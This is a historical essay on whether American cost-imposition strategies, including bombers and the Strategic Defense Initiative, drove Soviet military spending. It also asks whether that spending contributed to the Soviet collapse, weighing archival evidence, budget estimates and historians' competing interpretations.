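A spending habit strong enough to predict will probably produce much of the spending without any outside pressure. This is a problem for cost imposition, as the 1960s illustrate. McNamara held back a new low-flying bomber and capped the American missile force, partly in the hope that Moscow would show similar restraint. Balzer, who thinks this was a mistake, says the Soviets kept investing heavily in air defence. If they did so even after the Americans eased the pressure, something else may have driven the spending. The test is imperfect, however, because hundreds of B-52s remained in service.

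Schlesinger himself doubted that the Soviets responded closely to what America built. In 1968 he criticised McNamara for assuming that each side reacted promptly to the other's deployments, and described Soviet responses as slow. Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official, later attributed the growth of the Soviet missile force to "a kind of internal arms race" within the defence industry. Balzer uses this remark against McNamara, but if Soviet factories and commanders were competing mainly with one another, it also weakens the claim that the B-1 could force large new spending. Schlesinger could reply that bombers were a special case, because the Soviets had long feared them and had a whole armed service to defend against them.

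The United States cut its own air defences sharply in the 1960s, when Soviet bombers were few and missiles had become the greater danger. The Soviet Union, which faced a far larger bomber force, did not make similar cuts. This rough comparison fits the view that American bombers kept Soviet spending on air defence going. But the Soviet Union also had a separate air-defence service to protect the budget, and the United States did not, so the comparison cannot show whether the bombers or the service mattered more.

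In the 1980s, as the B-1, cruise missiles and the Pershing II ballistic missile entered service, Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose by 8 percent, according to Peter Westwick's history of stealth aircraft, which Balzer cites. Balzer does not say how much money this was, or how fast the budget would have grown without the new weapons. An 8 percent increase is hard to call ruinous, whatever part [total defence spending played in the Soviet collapse].

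It is also uncertain where the money came from. Andrew Krepinevich and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, say that the B-1 pushed the Soviets into air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities". Yet by 1975, after decades of heavy spending on air defence, the Soviet Union had 1,572 intercontinental missiles and 815 missiles on submarines, well above the American limits of 1,054 and 656. It might have built even more without that spending. But if Marshall was right that each part of the Soviet military kept its share of the budget, the Soviets could not easily have responded to a new bomber by moving money from the missile forces to the air-defence service. They would more likely have enlarged the whole military budget, at the expense of civilians.

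The policy can be defended even if the Soviet Union was already spending on air defence. May sees a rival's existing habits as an opportunity and recommends amplifying them. In 1989, The Heritage Foundation reported a different argument for the bombers from Marshall, who said that anti-aircraft missiles threatened the United States less than tanks or ballistic missiles would have. This is probably the strongest argument for the policy, because it does not depend on the cost comparison favouring the United States. Still, the Soviets supplied the missiles to North Vietnam, whose crews shot down 15 B-52s in December 1972, and the need to get past Soviet defences was one reason the B-2 became so expensive.

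### Did anyone in Moscow suspect a lure?

Soviet commentators eventually became alarmed by American strategy. Andre reports that Pravda, the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda and other publications ran scores of articles on the Competitive Strategies Initiative from the autumn of 1987. Many of the statements came from Georgy Arbatov, director of the Moscow institute that studied the United States. The Pentagon officials in charge of the Initiative circulated extracts to their colleagues, and Andre took the articles as evidence that Moscow understood and feared the programme.

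These statements are poor evidence of Soviet suspicion about the bombers. They were public and came decades after the Soviet Union had built most of its air defences. Andre was writing for the office that managed the Initiative, and he quotes no official who called the bombers a trap. Arbatov favoured lower military spending, and by 1990 he was arguing about it in print with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff. Like Eisenhower, he had a political reason to say that the enemy wanted his country to overspend. Balzer would have good reason to mention a Soviet leader who recognised the trap and spent the money anyway, but does not mention one.

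American secrecy cannot explain this. Marshall's report was classified, but in February 1975 Schlesinger told Congress that cruise missiles would impose "large additional expenditures for air defenses" on the Soviet Union. He wrote this in his published annual report, which any Soviet analyst could have read. The better explanation is that Soviet leaders saw air defence as protection against a real threat, rather than as a race someone else had invented. American bombers could carry nuclear weapons to Moscow, and leaders who remembered 1941 wanted protection from them. A Soviet leader might have guessed what Schlesinger was hoping for and still bought the air-defence missiles.

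Cost imposition therefore probably works best when the target does not see it as bait and would defend its response as common sense. The Soviet air-defence service had no reason to encourage doubts, and it could treat an American boast that bombers were forcing the Soviets to spend more as another argument for a larger budget. A new and unproven technology such as SDI gave the Americans no such advantage, because Soviet scientists could ask whether it would work before anyone had to pay for a response.

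## The Soviet response to Star Wars, 1983 to 1991

On 23 March 1983, Reagan announced that the United States would look for ways to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting programme, SDI, formally began in January 1984 and committed the government only to research. Scientists would study ground-based interceptors, interceptors on satellites, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers and particle beams, which would strike from orbit at or near the speed of light. A complete shield would have several layers, each reducing the number of missiles that reached the next. Nobody had yet built most of these weapons, and some might never work.

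The evidence of how Soviet officials argued about SDI is unusually good. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the Soviet defence industry and later described that industry's "internal arms race", kept official papers and notes. Podvig used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct what the Soviet Union decided and built.

### First alarm

Soviet leaders at first treated SDI as a threat, accusing the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. A shield that could not stop thousands of warheads might still stop the few that survived such a strike. American intelligence analysts had seen the same reasoning behind the Soviet Union's own missile defences. The United States was also about to place new missiles in Western Europe, within a few minutes' flight of Soviet territory. To Soviet leaders,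 the shield and the missiles looked like parts of one plan.

Most American accounts overlook a second Soviet fear, that SDI could be used to attack. Soviet officials called its devices "space-strike weapons", because a laser that could burn through a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, thinks this fear helps to explain why they reacted so strongly to a shield that their own scientists doubted. In June 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March, wrote to Reagan that the new systems could carry out a first strike "practically instantly". American physicists who studied such weapons for the State Department in 1986 judged them feasible but far less useful than nuclear missiles. Their finding did little to reassure Soviet planners, who judged a weapon by what it could do and put little trust in American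 assurances about its purpose.

The alarm had little immediate effect on Soviet programmes. In August 1983 Moscow proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but Podvig traces both steps mainly to earlier diplomacy. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found that no meeting dealt with anything linked to Reagan's announcement.

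### Velikhov's assessment

Soviet engineers had already tried to shoot down warheads with lasers in a large 1970s programme, Terra-3, which the government ended in 1978 because the lasers weren't good enough. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission set up a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

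Velikhov and his colleagues also organised a public study, in contact with American scientists who opposed SDI. The study was less reassuring than its reputation suggests. The Soviet scientists doubted that the shield would work, but they devoted a chapter of their 1984 report to space weapons that could hit targets on the ground, and warned that beam weapons would be especially effective in a first strike. Roald Sagdeev, a physicist who helped lead the study, later said that if Americans had oversold SDI, "we Russians overbought it".

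Scepticism about the technology also left open how the Soviet Union should respond. The official assessments recommended further research on directed energy in case the sceptics were wrong, and the defence industry could use that recommendation to ask for money.

### The programmes of July 1985

On 15 July 1985, only four months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership approved two very large collections of research projects. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, while SK-1000 covered space-based missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed its own shield, but the leadership did not commit to deploying one. At least at the research stage, the Soviet Union was matching the American programme.

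Most of the projects were not new. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite then under development, among them the Mir space station and the heavy rocket Energiya. Podvig thinks the industry bundled these projects with the answer to SDI to get more reliable access to resources. The table lists the main weapons from his account, including some outside the two collections.

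| Programme | Purpose | Origin | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Ground-based defence of Moscow | Before SDI, approved in 1978 | Entered trial service in 1989 |
| Skif | Anti-satellite laser in orbit | Before SDI, begun in 1976 | Test craft failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped by September |
| Kaskad | Anti-satellite interceptors in orbit | Before SDI, begun in 1976 | No flight test by 1990 |
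| IS-MU | Upgrade of a ground-launched anti-satellite system | Under way by 1984, from a system of the 1970s | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket fired from a fighter | Begun in 1984, in reply to an American weapon outside SDI | No flight test of the interceptor |
| Kamin | Space mines | New in 1985 | No flight test by 1990 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptor on a silo-based missile | New in 1985 | One test flight, in November 1990 |
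| Albatros | Missile with a gliding warhead to evade defences | Approved in 1987 as a counter to SDI | Missile cancelled in 1989; warhead flew twice in 1990 |

Even if the United States meant SDI to make the Soviet Union overspend, the Soviet response consisted mostly of projects that the country was already paying for. Podvig argues that the most expensive ones needed no additional resources when they became part of the response, and that most of the rest never went beyond paper research. He therefore thinks it unlikely that the response measurably strained the economy. He warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies mainly on what the industry tested and deployed. This method could miss spending on laboratories and design work, but it is unlikely to miss a Soviet equivalent of SDI.

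The industry won approval in 1985 for several reasons. It used an argument that had worked for years, that the Soviet Union must have whatever the United States was developing. Officials who worried that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely had little influence, because the industry did not normally consider such questions when making decisions, and they had no alternative plan. Arms control seemed to be collapsing, and the US government was openly discussing whether to abandon the limits in SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was also still building support within the leadership. All this fits Andrew Marshall's picture of a Soviet military whose parts each fought for their own budgets. The bureau that proposed Albatros, for example, was the only Soviet missile designer without an intercontinental missile under development.

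Skif shows how the industry's aims could differ from the country's. The July 1985 decision ordered a flight as early as 1986, although the laser was not ready and the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up. The mock-up grew into an 80-ton craft, 37 metres long, with targeting equipment and practice targets. By early 1987 Soviet diplomats were trying to ban weapons in space, and the government cancelled most of the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, allowed the launch only at the last moment. A guidance fault then sent the craft into the Pacific, which probably spared Moscow some embarrassment.

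### Gorbachev's fear of a losing race

In March 1986, according to Westwick, Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should stop being so afraid of SDI and urged them to overcome their "obsession with it". In the published notes of his foreign-policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev adds that the Americans were counting on Soviet fear and wanted to wear the country out. He was privately voicing the suspicion that SDI was bait, but he had approved the matching programmes eight months earlier.

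Gorbachev returned to the danger that October, a few days before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik. Senior military and diplomatic officials had drafted cautious instructions for the meeting, and he rejected them. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes Chernyaev's notes of what Gorbachev told the Politburo. The notes match minutes published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Gorbachev said the main goal was to prevent a new stage of the arms race. If the Soviet Union would not give way on some important questions, he said, it would be "drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength" and would lose, because it was already at the limit of what it could do.

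These words show that Gorbachev feared being dragged into a race, but he did not say here that the Americans had planned it. He was also trying to persuade his colleagues to accept concessions, and the prospect of a ruinous race was a good reason to accept them, much as Eisenhower's talk of Soviet economic aims had been a good reason to accept smaller budgets.

Historians disagree about how much the expense worried Gorbachev. Podvig (2013) puts the cost of the arms race "very far down" the leadership's list of concerns at the time of Reykjavik, behind the danger of a continuing nuclear build-up. In Kataev's papers, the cost-effectiveness of military programmes does not become a prominent subject until about 1988. This is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's remark about the limit of Soviet strength. The accounts may differ partly because Kataev worked in the department that oversaw the defence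 industry, where few people had reason to question its budget, while Chernyaev wanted deep cuts in weapons and would have noticed every argument for them. By the autumn of 1989, Chernyaev was writing in *Excerpts from Chernyaev's Theses Prepared for Gorbachev's Report to the Defense Council* that the build-up had added little to security and had badly affected the economy, but Moscow had already settled its response to SDI.

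Fear of the race led Gorbachev to pursue arms control and countermeasures at the same time. At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, he proposed halving long-range nuclear forces and removing Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe, as the Office of the Historian records. In return, he wanted both countries to commit for ten years to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and to confine work on space weapons to laboratories. Reagan rejected the laboratory limit, and the meeting ended without agreement. Two days later, the Politburo asked the military how it would structure its forces after large cuts, and asked for faster work on countermeasures to American missile defences.

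The two policies supported each other. If countermeasures were cheap, the Soviet Union could give up missiles without a firm limit on SDI, and a treaty would give it more time to prepare. A Soviet briefing paper for Reykjavik, which Holloway reproduces, put the country four to five years behind in research on space-based defences because of weaker computers, sensors and optics. The paper favoured keeping the ABM Treaty in force, partly so that the Soviet Union could do similar work and develop countermeasures. By seeking limits on SDI, Gorbachev was also, according to Podvig, in effect seeking American help in restraining his own defence industry, which insisted that the country could not reduce its forces while SDI continued.

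### Why the countermeasures could be cheap

The countermeasures exploited the way a long-range missile flies. While its engines burn, for the first few minutes, the missile is a bright, fragile target with all its warheads still on board. The Soviet SS-18 carried ten. The warheads then separate and coast through space for about 20 minutes before re-entering the atmosphere. SDI's planners wanted weapons in orbit so that they could destroy one missile early rather than hunt for ten warheads later.

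A faster-burning missile gives the defender less time to hit it while its engines are firing. Suppose a laser satellite needs five seconds to destroy each missile. If the engines burn for 300 seconds, it can destroy 60 missiles, but if they burn for 150 seconds, it can destroy only 30. The defender then needs twice as many satellites within range. Satellites circle the Earth, so most are out of range at any moment. If one in ten is in position, each extra satellite needed over the launch sites means ten more in orbit. The attacker can therefore force the defender to buy a larger fleet by paying for new engines. A faster-burning missile may also burn out while it is still too low for some weapons to reach.

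Other measures worked on the same principle. Spinning a missile spreads a laser's heat around its body, so the most exposed point receives only about a third as much. Soviet designers also studied a version of the SS-18 with eight second stages, which would present eight targets early in the flight instead of one. They estimated that it would carry nearly the same payload.

Decoys help with the missiles that get through. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. Ten warheads among 90 convincing balloons give the defender 100 objects to examine or shoot at. During re-entry, the air slows light decoys and separates them from the warheads, but by then the defender has very little time.

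Adding warheads is cruder, but it works even against an excellent shield. The briefing paper estimated that by 2010 to 2020 an American defence might, in theory, stop 99 percent of warheads. If the Soviet Union launched 7,500, the ceiling then under negotiation, 75 would still arrive. If it doubled its force, the United States would have to halve the share that got through to keep the number at 75, and that usually becomes harder as a defence approaches perfection. Soviet officers resisted cutting missiles while SDI continued because each cut would have made the shield more effective.

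Finally, the Soviet Union could attack the shield's satellites, which would follow predictable orbits. A single rocket might destroy a satellite that had cost far more to build and launch. The Naryad-V anti-satellite system would have used existing SS-19 missiles, and officials at one point discussed deploying up to a hundred.

The Politburo's request produced two programmes, which went to the Defense Council in July 1987 and won approval soon afterwards. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") covered better missiles, decoys and protected silos, and Kontseptsiya-R covered attacks on satellites. According to Podvig, the Soviet government estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000.

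These figures exaggerate the cost advantage of the asymmetric response. SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space programme, so it was much more than a copy of SDI, and Kontseptsiya-R left out the cost of new missiles. The comparison with D-20 is fairer, but D-20 mostly covered ground-based defences. The Soviet Union carried out none of the measures in Protivodeystviye, which remained contingency plans in case arms control failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Nobody therefore found out what a real contest between SDI and the countermeasures would have cost.

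Still, American officials accepted that the comparison mattered. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, said that a defence would be worth deploying only if expanding it cost less than the Soviet means of overcoming it. SDI never came close to passing this cost-exchange test, but Soviet officials could not be sure of that at the time. They admitted in the briefing paper that they might be exaggerating some American weapons because they lacked reliable information. Former American officials later alleged that the Pentagon had rigged a missile-defence test in 1984 to mislead the Soviets.

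### Why Moscow untied the package in 1987

After Reykjavik, Soviet negotiators refused to agree to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without agreements on long-range weapons and missile defence. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, issued after the summit and published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Reagan complained that this package focused on "killing" SDI. Soviet officials had long disagreed about what to put first. According to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, one camp wanted to start with missiles, where agreement seemed most likely, while the General Staff and its allies in the foreign ministry wanted to concentrate on SDI.

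The Politburo dropped the link on 26 February 1987. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that the reasons were mainly political. Earlier that month, a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, had told Soviet officials in Moscow that the package was blocking progress. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, a close ally of Gorbachev, sent him a memorandum urging him to untie the package. His argument, which did not depend on SDI, was that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and that only a major initiative could produce a treaty in that time. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, and a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

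Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasures, which he thinks gave the leadership the confidence to negotiate without requiring limits on SDI. This is only part of the answer, because the Defense Council did not consider the two programmes until July. But the work was already under way, and a Soviet memorandum from late January had described many of the measures. The countermeasures may have made Yakovlev's proposal look safe without being the reason for it.

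Another popular explanation credits Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December 1986. In February 1987 Sakharov told a forum in Moscow, with Gorbachev in the audience, that SDI would not work and that the package was a mistake. Westwick doubts that one man, only weeks back from exile, could have changed national policy.

The treaty was also worth having for its own sake because it would remove the American Pershing II missiles from West Germany. These could reach Soviet territory so quickly that Soviet commanders feared them more than most other weapons. The treaty would not limit the intercontinental missiles that SDI was meant to stop, so the Soviet Union would keep its means of overwhelming a shield. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under its terms,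 and the United States destroyed 846.

At the Washington summit, Gorbachev told Reagan to go ahead with SDI if he wanted to: "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." Around the same time, in *Delusions Threaten Real Politics*, an article for the Los Angeles Times, he accused the United States of wanting to "bleed the Soviet Union white economically" through the arms race, and called the scheme naive. This public accusation is consistent with his private remarks of March 1986.

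Soviet negotiators continued to link SDI to the talks on long-range weapons until September 1989, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the link without the usual approval from the military, the security service and the defence industry. By then the Americans had scaled back their plans, and their beam weapons looked further away than ever.

### Did SDI hasten arms control or delay it?

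Admirers of SDI have a weak case for crediting it with bringing the Soviet Union back to arms talks in 1985. The Soviet side had walked out in November 1983 over the American missiles in Europe, and Podvig finds that it came back with essentially the same positions. Its internal studies did not specifically account for SDI until about 1985, after the decision to return. Admirers also claim that SDI then frightened Gorbachev into concessions.

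The claim about concessions is stronger. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered enormous arms cuts on condition that Reagan limit SDI, which looks like an attempt to bargain the programme away. Podvig replies that Gorbachev wanted the cuts anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. He finds no sign in the documents that Moscow considered trading missiles for limits, and the Soviet leadership was prepared to postpone reductions until Washington changed its mind. Notes published by the National Security Archive (2006) support Podvig on Gorbachev's aims, since Gorbachev repeatedly told his staff before the summit that he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. But Podvig gives too little weight to Gorbachev's statement to the Politburo that concessions were necessary to prevent a new stage of the arms race, since SDI was the most obvious candidate for that stage.

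SDI's critics have the stronger argument when they say it delayed arms control. The dispute over laboratory testing broke up the Reykjavik meeting, and the 1987 treaty became possible only after Moscow separated it from SDI. START, a treaty on long-range weapons, was not signed until 1991. But SDI was not the only cause of the delay. The American military opposed giving up ballistic missiles, and Kissinger's group told their Soviet hosts that Congress would never have ratified what the two leaders had discussed. By 30 October 1986, Gorbachev was prepared to accept some SDI tests outside the laboratory, but the Reagan administration was retreating from its own offers and would soon be caught up in the Iran-Contra scandal. SDI probably made Gorbachev more eager for an agreement but also made it harder to reach one.

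SDI also failed to persuade the Soviet Union that investing in ballistic missiles was futile, which was one of its stated purposes. The Soviet Union declined to build its own Star Wars, but its designers started work on missiles that could get past a shield, and some of this work continued after the country dissolved. One project became the Topol-M, which Russia first deployed in 1997. The gliding warhead from Albatros flew again in 2004, and a descendant of it, Avangard, entered service in Russia in 2019.

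## Did arms spending ruin the Soviet Union?

The Soviet response to SDI cost little, but SDI was only one part of the American military build-up of the 1980s. Many people believe that the whole build-up bankrupted the Soviet Union. When Reagan died in June 2004, the Pentagon's news service wrote that Soviet spending to keep up with the Americans "eventually broke their bank". Arms Control Wonk's *Lies, damn lies and statistics* (2004) quotes that line and calls the idea a persistent myth with dangerous implications. The Soviet case is still the usual precedent for people who hope to exhaust a rival by racing it, and for those, including some Chinese writers, who fear that a rival is trying to exhaust them. An essay in Inside Story warns that the belief gives Americans unrealistic expectations about what they can achieve against China today.

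The claim is true only if Soviet military spending rose sharply in response to America and that rise did more harm than the economy's other troubles. Both points are hard to check because the Soviet government hid the figures.

### Measuring a hidden budget

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union published a defence budget of 17 to 18 billion rubles a year, which in 1980 came to 2.8 percent of gross national product (GNP, a measure close to GDP). In *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, Harrison (2003) calls the published figures "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials later explained that the government paid for weapons and military research under a budget heading for developing the national economy, so the published figure covered little more than the running costs of the armed forces.

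Most Soviet leaders did not know the real figure either. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to data on the defence industry, and that even Politburo members could not see it. A government in that position would struggle to tell whether a rival was making it overspend.

Even an honest budget would have been hard to interpret, because planners set the prices. Weapons factories and their suppliers received large subsidies. According to one estimate that Harrison cites, the 34 billion rubles that the military paid for weapons in 1988 bought goods that really cost 79 billion.

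The CIA ignored the official Soviet budget. Its analysts counted the tanks, missiles and soldiers, worked out what each would cost in dollars, and converted the total into rubles. CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts the defense burden at about 8 percent of GNP in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices. Such gaps arise partly because dollar prices value poorly paid Soviet conscripts at American soldiers' pay. Later the agency learned of a Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, more than twice its own estimate, and revised its estimate upwards, which made the same forces look like a much heavier burden.

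The table gives estimates for 1980 from Harrison's survey. SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Defense Intelligence Agency is part of the Pentagon, and Dmitri Steinberg was an economist who tried to reconstruct the hidden accounts.

| Estimate | Billion rubles | Share of GNP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17 | 2.8 |
| SIPRI | 49 | 7.9 |
| Soviet budget on the fuller basis adopted in 1989 | 49 | 7.9 |
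| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1 |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3 |
| Konoplev report, adjusted | 138 | 22.3 |

The highest figure comes from a document that may be a fake. In 1991 or 1992, the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a secret report, dated January 1981 and signed by a party official named Boris Konoplev. Its main items are suspiciously neat shares of the total, such as exactly 40 percent for upkeep of the armed forces and exactly 25 percent for weapons. Harrison gave the document 21 points out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, "about what one would get by tossing a coin". Gorbachev later wrote that the true burden was 20 percent, but never made clear where he got the figure.

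Greater openness did not settle how much the Soviet Union spent on defence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported that the Soviet defence minister still claimed 3 percent in March 1989, while Gorbachev admitted to 9 percent in May. American intelligence still estimated 15 to 17 percent, and the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American pressure group, said 23 to 25 percent.

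### The same forces, different burdens

Estimates of the defense burden also vary because the size of the economy is uncertain. The CIA put Soviet defense spending at 94 billion rubles in 1980. That is 15.2 percent of the Soviet statistical office's GNP figure of 619 billion rubles. It is 14.2 percent of the 661.9 billion given by the two former officials, though Harrison suspects that they mistyped 619. A third GNP figure, 560.8 billion, values output at its cost of production and excludes sales taxes. It raises the burden to 16.8 percent, although a strict calculation would reprice the forces in the same way.

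The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) note in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that many economists think the CIA overstated Soviet output. If output was a fifth below 619 billion rubles, the same 94 billion in military spending comes to 19 percent of it. A lower estimate of Soviet output therefore usually implies a heavier military burden, even if the estimate of military spending stays the same.

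A burden of 15 percent is very high for peacetime, but it does not have to be ruinous. The United States spent more than 10 percent of GDP on defence in the 1950s and still grew well, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) points out. Harrison explains that when defence takes money from consumption, people live worse but the economy can grow as fast as before, and when it takes money from investment, growth slows for a time and then recovers. Studies of market economies have found no consistent link between military spending and growth.

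The Soviet economy may have been more vulnerable. It seems to have had more difficulty than market economies in replacing workers with machines, and may therefore have needed to invest a larger share of output each year just to keep growing. If so, even spending a constant share of output on defence would have hurt more over time.

### When Soviet spending rose

The largest increase in Soviet military spending came well before Reagan took office. A joint report by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, covered in 1986 by the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, found that spending grew by nearly half between 1965 and 1975. Growth then slowed to about 2 percent a year. The historian Frances FitzGerald, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, puts the growth rate at 1.3 percent, with spending on new weapons almost flat for a decade. The American military budget grew by an average of 8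 percent a year during the Reagan build-up.

The joint report found that military spending had still risen as a share of GNP, from 12–14 percent in the early 1970s to 15–17 percent in the early 1980s, because the economy was growing even more slowly. In an earlier secret paper, the CIA had estimated that the share was about 14 percent and had been roughly constant since 1965. Neither estimate shows a jump after Reagan took office in 1981.

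Weinberger told Congress that the Soviet Union had been raising its defence spending by 5 percent a year for a decade. CIA analysts were already finding much slower growth, according to a February 1983 Boston Globe article in the files of the Reagan Library. Weinberger used the supposed Soviet increases to justify American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the later story that the Soviet Union was struggling to keep up with American spending.

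The better evidence of a Soviet reaction comes from the middle of the decade. According to History News Network, in late 1984, after the first new American missiles had arrived in Europe, the Soviet leadership wrote a 45 percent increase in military spending into its next five-year plan. That would have meant growth of nearly 8 percent a year, but spending grew 4.3 percent a year from 1985 to 1987. Gorbachev began cutting the military budget in 1988 and, in FitzGerald's account, brought it back to its 1980 level. The two former Soviet officials put the peak slightly later, in 1988–89.

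If military spending grew at 4.3 percent a year instead of 1.3 percent, it would be about 9 percent higher after three years. If defence already took 15 percent of output, the extra cost by 1987 was about 1.4 percent of output. Even if America provoked the whole acceleration, that was too little to bankrupt the Soviet economy, though it was a real cost when the economy was stagnating.

### What else went wrong

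Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960. Studies described in Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* found that the efficiency with which Soviet industry used labour and capital rose by nearly 5 percent a year from 1954 to 1960, but by only about 2 percent a year over the next three years. Industrial growth fell sharply again after 1975. In 1983 the CIA mainly blamed cuts in planned investment, shortages of raw materials, slow growth in energy supplies and congested railways. It listed the priority given to the military among several further causes. The military also took many of the best scientists and engineers, and defence budgets would not include that loss.

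Allies were another expense. Brooks and Wohlforth cite an internal Soviet estimate that foreign aid alone cost 2 percent of GDP at the start of the 1980s, more than the extra military spending of 1985 to 1987. The Soviet Union also supplied Eastern Europe with fuel and raw materials that it could have sold to the West, and in return received goods that few other buyers would have wanted. It lent heavily to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria after the Polish crisis of 1981.

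The world price of oil, the main Soviet export, roughly halved in 1986. The country had a small surplus in its dealings in Western currencies that year, but by the first half of 1990 it had a deficit of almost $12 billion. The war in Afghanistan did great political damage, but its effect on the accounts is harder to see. FitzGerald notes that total military spending did not rise as much as one might have expected from the war.

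The final collapse came during Gorbachev's reforms, as these figures from Brooks and Wohlforth show.

| Year | Growth in output (%) | Budget deficit (% of GDP) | Internal debt (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 1987 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 22 |
| 1988 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 36 |
| 1989 | 1.5 | 11 | 43 |
| 1990 | −12 | 14 | 55 |
| 1991 | −13 | 20 | not available |

A law that took effect in 1988 gave factory managers more control over output and wages, but most prices stayed fixed. Wages rose faster than the supply of goods, and shops emptied. Planners lost much of their power to direct supplies before markets could take over. Harrison points out that Gorbachev eased the pressure of military spending before the economy collapsed, so the timing doesn't fit a model in which that pressure continues until the economy breaks.

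### Did American pressure cause the reforms?

Those who credit Reagan can accept much of this and still argue that Gorbachev would not have attempted such risky reforms without American pressure. Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, names Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) as the standard statement of the case that Reagan won. Schweizer argues that the administration deliberately attacked the Soviet economy, partly through the arms build-up. He also says the administration encouraged Saudi Arabia to lower the price of oil by pumping more. But Saudi Arabia had its own reason to do this, since it had cut production for years to support the price and had lost much of its market.

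Some of the people involved agree with Schweizer. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser in 1982 and 1983, was proud of using economic warfare and military power to make the Soviets change their behaviour. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, rejects this account but concedes that many Soviet officials and officers have said similar things. A young Russian told the American defense secretary in 1992 that the B-2 bomber and SDI had convinced his countrymen that they could not compete unless they changed.

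George Shultz, the secretary of state, denied that Reagan had a strategy to ruin the Soviet Union by making it overspend on arms. In November 1983, senior officials, including Shultz and Weinberger, met to clarify their policy. Jack Matlock, the diplomat who organised the meetings, recalled that nobody argued for bringing the Soviet Union down. They thought that trying to exploit its economic problems would only make its leaders more resistant to change. If Matlock is right, the build-up was an attempt to bargain from strength, and any ruin it caused was not deliberate.

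Several Soviet insiders say the pressure hardly mattered. Chernyaev said that American rhetoric and armaments had perhaps "played no role whatsoever" in Soviet decisions. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador to Washington, wrote that Star Wars caused "only an acceptable small rise in defense spending". In *The Great Transition* (1994), the historian Raymond Garthoff gives Gorbachev the main credit for ending the Cold War. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* reports that scholars who searched the Soviet archives found no sign that the Soviet Union had exhausted its economy in a panicked response to the American build-up. American pressure may even have delayed change. In the early 1980s it led Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, to conclude that only invincible armed forces could keep the peace. Leffler thinks Reagan helped most by negotiating and by earning Gorbachev's trust,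 which made it easier for Gorbachev to make cuts.

Chernyaev overstates his case, since his own notes record Gorbachev's fear of an arms race beyond Soviet strength. Chernyaev also had reason to present the reforms as his leader's free choice. But Gorbachev feared the next round of the race, and he could have changed course to avoid its cost even if existing arms spending had not ruined the country.

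Brooks and Wohlforth offer a third explanation, that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the rivalry, whatever Reagan did. By the CIA's generous estimate, its economy peaked in 1970 at 57 percent of the size of America's. In the decade before Gorbachev took over, it grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than America's. It was also falling behind in technology. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States nearly 8.7 million. Western companies were increasingly sharing the cost of research across borders, especially in fields with military uses, such as electronics and aerospace, while Soviet industry had to manage largely alone.

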